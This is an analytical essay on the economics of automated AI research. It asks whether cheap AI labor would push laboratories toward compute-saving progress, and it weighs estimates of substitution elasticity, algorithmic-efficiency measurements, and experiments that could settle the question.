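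Both results follow from a fall in labor's share of spending. If calculations are the other input, laboratories spent a larger share on them as they became cheaper relative to labor, which happens only if σ is above one. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to labor. If experiments are the input, the increase in their share therefore implies a σ below one.

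The disagreement is really about B, the multiplier on compute. Counting only experiments near the frontier amounts to assuming that B fell as the largest models grew, since each chip then supplied a smaller part of an experiment. A laboratory that minimizes its costs chooses

E/L = constant × (w/r)^σ × B^(σ−1)

where E is experimental compute, L is labor, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The first version of the model leaves B out. If B actually changed by g percent for every 1 percent rise in w/r, the first version measures σ + (σ − 1)g instead of σ. An estimate of 2.58 then corresponds to the following values:

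| Change in B for each 1% rise in w/r | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| +1% | 1.79 |
| 0 | 2.58 |
| −3% | 0.21 |

This calculation treats every change as a smooth trend, so the exact values mean little. But it shows that we cannot infer σ from spending data unless we already know how B changed, which is part of what we wanted to use σ to predict.

The data also have problems. Whitfill and Wu could not separate researchers from other staff, and they filled gaps in the pay data from job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each laboratory was using. Their weakest assumption is that research compute was always one third of training compute, a figure they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent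 to final training runs.

The estimates would be affected if the ratio changed over time, but not if it was wrong by the same factor every year. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

They argue against the first version on the grounds that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. This test is weaker than it looks because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable was already part of the dependent variable.

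### Do useful experiments have to grow with the models?

Four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Forethought argued against the assumption behind their second version, saying that progress had not slowed as frontier experiments became scarcer. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagreed about the same point. One expected the compute needed for relevant experiments to have grown along with the largest training runs. Another cared about reaching fixed milestones, such as automated AI research, and saw no reason for the necessary scale to rise over time.

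Whether a laboratory would choose to save compute may depend on what it wants to learn. It can keep its experiments at last year's scale if it wants an algorithm that would train last year's model with less compute, but it may need larger experiments to find out what will work in next year's much larger model.

Forethought also argues that different routes to better AI depend on compute to different degrees. If large experiments became the bottleneck, a laboratory could instead improve the software around its models or collect data from their use. It would choose whichever route made the best use of abundant labor, and this choice would bring σ close to one in the long run. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If that is right, cheaper AI labor would shift the incentive toward saving compute, but only gradually.

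Estimates of σ also leave out differences in researchers' ability. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if all the researchers at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. But better researchers also choose better experiments, so the guess may reflect B as much as σ.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This σ describes how well research tasks substitute for one another, and the paper's model has no experimental compute, so the figure isn't independent evidence about compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Until somebody runs such an experiment, we cannot tell whether cheaper AI labor would strengthen or weaken the incentive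 to save compute.

### How a laboratory could save compute

A laboratory could run smaller and better-designed experiments and, as Forethought suggests, stop some of them early. In another Forethought publication, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers also pointed to removing subtle bugs and allocating resources better.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, and a full test of each takes one unit of compute. It gives each idea a trial run that uses a hundredth of the compute, then fully tests the ten that look best. This takes 11 units instead of the 100 needed to test every idea fully. If all the good ideas are among those ten, the laboratory learns as much from about a ninth of the compute, so B has risen about ninefold. Discarding weak ideas before running anything, or ending a run when its early results are poor, also raises B.

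But some algorithms work only at large scale, as Forethought's interviews also found. If half the good ideas fail their trial runs for this reason, the laboratory finds half as many, and B rises only 4.5-fold. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The trial runs may therefore miss the most valuable ideas.

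### Could the savings continue?

In Acemoglu's model, progress can augment a single input forever only if research keeps improving it by the same percentage, however much it has already improved. Screening ideas with small runs cannot keep producing such gains. Even if the small runs used no compute, the laboratory would still have to run the ten full tests, so B could rise at most tenfold. To raise B further, it would have to predict better which of those ten ideas will work.

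Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. If that code is already 50 percent efficient, it can improve by at most a factor of two. But other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may continue to. B could therefore keep growing if researchers find new kinds of savings as the old ones run out, but there is no good evidence on whether they would.

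Rising difficulty alone would not stop laboratories from looking for ways to save compute. Suppose a 1 percent gain in B takes three times as much effort to find as a 1 percent gain in labor productivity. The laboratory then prefers to save compute only if compute's share is above 75 percent. With σ below one, the share would eventually pass that level, or any other level below 100 percent, if AI labor kept getting cheaper. A true ceiling on B would end the search, because there would be no better methods left to find, however strong the incentive.

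Past experience may make compute-saving methods look harder to find than they are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues call this directed technical change, but leave modeling it to future work.

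### Finding the savings also takes compute

Scientists in Acemoglu's main model need no machines to invent better ones, so a shortage of machines doesn't make it harder to find ways to economize on them. AI laboratories do need compute for their research, because someone has to carry out a large run to learn whether a small one predicts it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute behind published innovations and warns that testing them at scale may take much more than the original research did.

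This can reverse the incentive. Take the laboratory with σ = 0.5, and suppose that a compute-saving project and a labor-augmenting project initially cost the same and would each bring a 1 percent improvement. The compute-saving project uses compute and labor in the same proportions as the rest of the laboratory, while the labor-augmenting project uses only AI labor. When AI labor becomes ten times cheaper, the compute-saving project's cost falls to 43 percent of its original level and the labor-augmenting project's cost falls to 10 percent. The compute-saving project is then worth about three times as much as the labor-augmenting project but costs more than four times as much, so the labor-augmenting project yields 37 percent more value per dollar.

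However, labor-augmenting research may also need a lot of compute. Making an AI researcher more capable can require large training runs, while an experimental design that saves compute might come mostly from thinking. If the two kinds of project use the same mix of inputs, their costs fall equally and the cost-share rule applies. If labor-augmenting projects use more compute, the incentive to save compute is stronger than the cost shares suggest. The direction of research therefore depends on both σ and how much compute each kind of project uses.

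### Who gets the benefit?

In Acemoglu's model, inventors earn their income from patents. A laboratory that develops a better way to choose experiments can benefit without a patent by using the method itself, like the firms in Irmen and Tabaković's model, which improve their own machines and workers. It needs to keep the method secret only to stay ahead of its rivals.

Secrets do leak. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use a technique inspired by computer vision research, and that OpenAI often draws on academic research. AIs that do research might keep secrets better than human researchers, because, as Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), they presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a competitor. But leaks affect the direction of research only if one kind of method leaks more easily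 than the other.

Sales are a more direct reason to favor labor-augmenting research. A better AI researcher may also be a better product, while customers have little use for a better way to choose training experiments. In the example with σ = 0.5, a 1 percent gain in compute is worth $520,000 more to the laboratory's own research than a 1 percent gain in AI labor, so the gain in AI labor would be the better investment if it also brought in more than $520,000 of profit from customers. This is Acemoglu's market size effect, applied to a market outside the laboratory. Compute-saving methods could also have value outside the laboratory if they made training or running the models cheaper.

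### AI labor runs on chips

In Acemoglu's economy, wages can rise while the return on machines stays constant. The price of AI labor has no such independence from the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers as AK/c, where A is algorithmic quality, K is the compute that runs them and c is the compute that one researcher would need if A were one. If a unit of compute costs r, an AI researcher therefore costs cr/A. The relative price is

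price of an AI researcher / price of compute = c/A

Once a laboratory has fully automated its research, a change in the price of chips gives it no new reason to favor either kind of improvement. If the price doubles, AI researchers and experiments both become twice as expensive. The incentive changes only when better algorithms reduce the compute that each AI researcher needs. A chip shortage does matter while people still do much of the work, because it makes experiments more expensive relative to human labor.

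*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experimental compute limits research, a laboratory should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researcher, because AI researchers use the same chips as experiments. This is true if additional ideas of the same quality have no value. But if their value only diminishes, running some AI researchers can still be worthwhile, especially once they need little compute.

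Laboratories can also respond to scarcity by buying more chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Such purchases reduce the need for compute-augmenting progress but raise the return to it. If a tenth of that sum went to experiments, a method that saved 1 percent of experimental compute would be worth about $570 million.

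### How quickly could research change direction?

In Acemoglu's economy, effective capital grew by 4 percent a year relative to effective labor, and inventors took ten years to switch from capital to labor. If the ratio between the two inputs tripled every year, the same change in shares would take four to five months. An AI laboratory could therefore face a strong incentive to change direction much sooner than a national economy would.

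*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the output of AI labor from a given amount of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, AI labor becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute in two and a half years, though other plausible rates imply anything from about one year to five and a half. These rates describe the recent past, and AI labor would become cheaper faster if AI research accelerated.

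How soon new methods would follow is harder to predict. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize research in days or weeks to make better use of abundant labor. But experiments take time however fast the researchers think. Trammell notes that some steps in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, and that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make each one faster.

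Suppose each round of experiments improves B by 10 percent and must finish before the next begins. A tenfold gain then takes 24 rounds, which is less than six months if each round lasts a week and two years if each lasts a month. With monthly rounds, B grows only 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, if AI labor grew tenfold a year while the number of chips stayed fixed and σ were 0.5, compute's share of cost would rise from 50 to 91 percent within two years, even though the laboratory was saving compute as fast as it could.

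A very fast acceleration would leave even less time for each round. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If AI labor grew by the same factor, B would have to grow by that factor too to keep the shares constant. If each round raised B by 10 percent, this would take 121 rounds, or one every three days. If each round doubled B, it would take 17 rounds, or one about every three weeks. The algorithms behind the acceleration might also reduce the compute that experiments need, and the laboratory would then need fewer rounds devoted to saving compute.

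If σ is close to one, as Forethought expects, the incentive to save compute would also come late. With σ at 0.83, AI labor has to become a thousand times cheaper before a compute-saving improvement is worth about three times as much as a labor-augmenting one. If AI labor grew 100,000-fold in a year at a steady rate, that would take seven months. The laboratory would then have five months left to develop and test compute-saving methods, while its AI labor grew another hundredfold.

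## What measurements show about the direction of AI progress

Theory predicts a turn toward saving compute only if AI labor multiplies faster than chips. Recent growth rates give a first test of that premise:

| Quantity | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| AI chips in the world | about 3.3-fold a year |
| Staff at leading laboratories | two- to threefold a year |
| Compute used to train notable models | four- to fivefold a year since 2010 |
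| Anthropic's spending on compute | fourfold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | threefold a year |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs internal coding agents | 100-fold in six months |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The other figures come from Cunningham and colleagues.

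Only the last row describes AI labor, and growth at that pace cannot continue for long because AI labor's share of compute cannot exceed 100 percent. A share that rises 100-fold must start at 1 percent or less. Once the split of compute is stable, AI labor can outgrow experimental compute only if each chip runs more or better AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates this gain at about 2.5-fold a year. If the chips for both uses also grew 3.3-fold a year, AI labor would grow about eightfold. The premise has therefore probably become true for AI labor in 2026, although it was false for human researchers over the past decade.

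METR's 2026 investigation of research at Anthropic also suggests that AI labor is growing quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

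METR credited AI with 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50 percent, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in step with its AI labor. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute both double, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and AI accounts for less than that because part of the labor is human.

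This formula sets the elasticity of substitution σ to one, so it cannot show whether compute is becoming a bottleneck. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic bought compute to match its AI labor, the company had not yet faced the scarcity that would push it to save compute.

The leading laboratories may be able to keep buying chips this way for some time, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If they held 40 percent of the world's AI compute, for example, they could outgrow the total supply by a factor of 2.5 before they had all of it. Speeding up chip production would be harder. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that much faster growth in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition is another obstacle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it caused at least 20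 American data center projects to be canceled in the first three months of 2026.

### Training compute and experimental compute

Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern training compute, not the experimental compute that the theory is about. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments of 10^22 operations each and finds a method that halves the compute its largest model needs. The next year, it needs 2,000 such experiments to find a way to halve it again. Algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, but the second discovery took twice as much experimental compute. A graph of algorithmic efficiency would show steady compute-saving progress, although the laboratory had not become any better at saving experimental compute.

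Some methods reduce a model's training compute by using more compute elsewhere. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train. The implied gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute that trained BERT. The same problem arises when a laboratory uses one model to write training data for another.

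### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

Epoch AI's 2026 review covers estimates by Anson Ho and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, an estimate by Aaron Scher from 2025, and an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI also gives its own best guess, which includes the later stages of training that the other estimates capture only partly or not at all.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Plausible range |
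|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Researchers measure gains in training efficiency in two ways. One is to choose a level of capability and track how much training compute models use to reach it over time. This method is simple, but few models are suitable for it, so a single pair can give an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after a competitor, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would rise 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times, in a year.

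The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2024 model that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any date. But laboratories with larger budgets may also have better algorithms, in which case the model cannot separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

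Case studies suggest that algorithmic efficiency has grown several-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Efficiency has probably grown quickly, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether its growth sped up when AI labor became abundant.

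### Better algorithms or better data?

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied programs that classify images. They found that algorithmic progress mostly reduced the need for compute rather than for data, and that the compute requirement halved about every nine months. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues instead attributed most progress to better use of data. Epoch AI considers this result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

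Both kinds of progress save training compute. Training a language model takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text it learns from. If a new method lets a model learn as much from half the text, training takes about half as many operations. Progress that augments data in the production function for models can therefore also count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

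Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of better data and better recipes for building models. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they imply a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

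These models were very small, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones, which have room to learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making more compute usable, for example by preventing long training runs from breaking down. Their experiment could not measure this effect because none of its runs was large.

The finding matters for future research because laboratories can search for better data by trial and error. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could train models on different data and see which performs best. If AI researchers made progress this way, they would save training compute by running many more experiments. Cheap AI labor would then increase demand for experimental compute, and each discovery might need as much of it as before.

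### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of a gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the innovations they tested, including the change of network described below, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

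Much of the rest appeared only at larger scales. Around 2017, researchers began to replace the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew as Gundlach and colleagues used more compute. By extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

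Such gains can look like continuing progress even when nobody is inventing anything. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage keeps growing with compute at this rate and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, this single invention raises measured efficiency about 1.8-fold a year.

The transformer's advantage depends on how much compute the laboratory uses, so it is not compute-augmenting progress in the sense of Uzawa's theorem, where the multiplier on an input depends only on the date. If laboratories stopped enlarging their training runs, this source of measured progress would also stop.

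However, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), while frontier models have many thousands of times more. The study also leaves out the later stages of training. It is good evidence that some important innovations help more at large scales, but weaker evidence that they explain most progress at the frontier.

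### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence from inside a laboratory. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A lower loss is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's article, also gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

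| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one training run.

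This is strong evidence of progress that saves training compute, and it counts against the view that better algorithms always need larger training runs. But it does not show that Anthropic has learned to save experimental compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) all need a lot of it.

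By a rough calculation, a single training run now takes a small share of Anthropic's compute spending. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to almost $40 billion a year, so such a run would take about 0.35 percent of it. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, and there is no public figure for experiments. Still, a company can economize greatly on each training run while its research uses more compute than ever.

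The measured speed of progress also depends on the measure. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores differ by 10.5 points. If a point corresponds to as much compute as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, this gap equals a fivefold increase in training compute. Part of the gap may be a real gain in efficiency, and part may come from extra compute for reinforcement learning, which outsiders cannot see. At OpenAI, progress measured by pretraining loss has been about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, according to a METR analysis that 机器之心 describes, but progress measured by capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

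### Why output and inputs are not enough

Even perfect records of a laboratory's inputs and research output would not be enough to determine the direction of technical change. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their prices cannot identify both σ and the direction without restricting how technology may change.

Suppose a laboratory begins with one unit each of labor and experimental compute, and each accounts for half of its research cost. Some years later, it has ten times the labor and three times the compute. Its research effort has grown tenfold, and compute's share of cost has risen to 60 percent. With a CES function, the multiplier on compute is

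B = (R/E) × (2s)^(σ/(σ−1))

where R is research effort, E is experimental compute and s is compute's share. This is the same method that Hassler and colleagues used for energy. A similar formula gives the multiplier on labor. For every σ other than one, there is a pair of multipliers that fits the data exactly:

| σ | Multiplier on compute | Multiplier on labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
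| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

If σ = 0.5, the records imply that progress was mainly compute-augmenting, as the theory predicts for a laboratory short of compute. If σ = 0.8, they imply that it was mainly labor-augmenting. If σ = 2, they imply that methods for using labor became worse while methods for using compute improved greatly.

Economists therefore have to add an assumption. Hassler and colleagues, for example, assumed that technical change is smooth. Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers' ability to extrapolate from small experiments did not change, which rules out an important kind of compute-augmenting progress.

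Jakub Growiec, Peter McAdam and Jakub Mućk estimated σ between research labor and research capital, such as laboratory equipment, at about 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole. With equal weights and a σ of 0.75, unlimited labor could raise research effort at most eightfold if capital stayed fixed. This is some reason to expect that labor and compute are complements in AI research too. But an estimate from time-series data also depends on assumptions about technical change, and labor may substitute for chips more or less easily than for equipment in other sciences.

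A further problem in AI research is that nobody observes research effort directly. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at one, assuming that the inputs did not become more productive. The return could instead be one half if better research methods tripled effective effort each year, on top of the growth in inputs. If labor and compute each made up half of cost and all the improvement was in compute, the productivity of compute, B, would have had to grow about ninefold a year. With existing data, researchers cannot distinguish a high return to research from rapid compute-augmenting progress.

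### Experiments that could separate them

An experiment could measure σ by varying labor and compute while holding research methods fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly varying only compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both, and using AI labor to make this cheaper. They also suggest surveying managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

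Doubling the inputs may not be enough, however. The table shows research effort when a team gets more labor but the same compute, starting from equal shares:

| σ | With twice the labor | With ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 |

Doubling the labor gives such similar results for different values of σ that luck in finding good ideas could easily hide the differences. Using ten times the labor separates high from low values much better, which would be very expensive with human researchers but feasible with AI ones. Giving a team ten times as much of both inputs would show whether the measured results grow in proportion to effort.

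The length of the experiment also affects the estimated σ. In a few days, a team with abundant AI labor can use existing methods more thoroughly. Over several months, it may invent better ways to choose experiments, in which case the estimate would include some compute-augmenting progress.

A laboratory could measure that progress separately by keeping a set of research problems secret and giving them to its AI researchers once a year. The same version of the AI system would solve them each time, first with the old research methods and then with the new ones. If the new methods produced equally good answers with the same labor and half the experimental compute, B would have doubled.

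One existing test, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, comes close to measuring a skill that could save compute. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. Better decisions could avoid wasted experiments, but the percentage does not measure how much compute they saved.

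### What laboratories could record

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on spending over time on human researchers, experiments and AI labor. These records would show whether AI labor is growing faster than experimental compute. Combined with an experimental estimate of σ and a measure of research output, they would also make it possible to do the calculation in the table of multipliers above.

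Laboratories could learn more by recording, for each new method in a released model, how much compute and AI labor they used to find and test it, including failed attempts, and how much training compute it saved. They could also record how often small experiments correctly predicted the results of large ones. If these predictions were right 60 percent of the time one year and 90 percent the next, on equally difficult questions, researchers could skip many of the large runs they previously needed to check their ideas.

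Comparing laboratories could test whether scarcity causes this kind of progress. If Acemoglu's theory applies and σ is below one, laboratories with many AI researchers but few chips should put more effort into saving experimental compute than laboratories with plenty of both. The projects they choose would be better evidence than the methods they use, because a laboratory short of chips can copy a method that a rival with more chips discovered.
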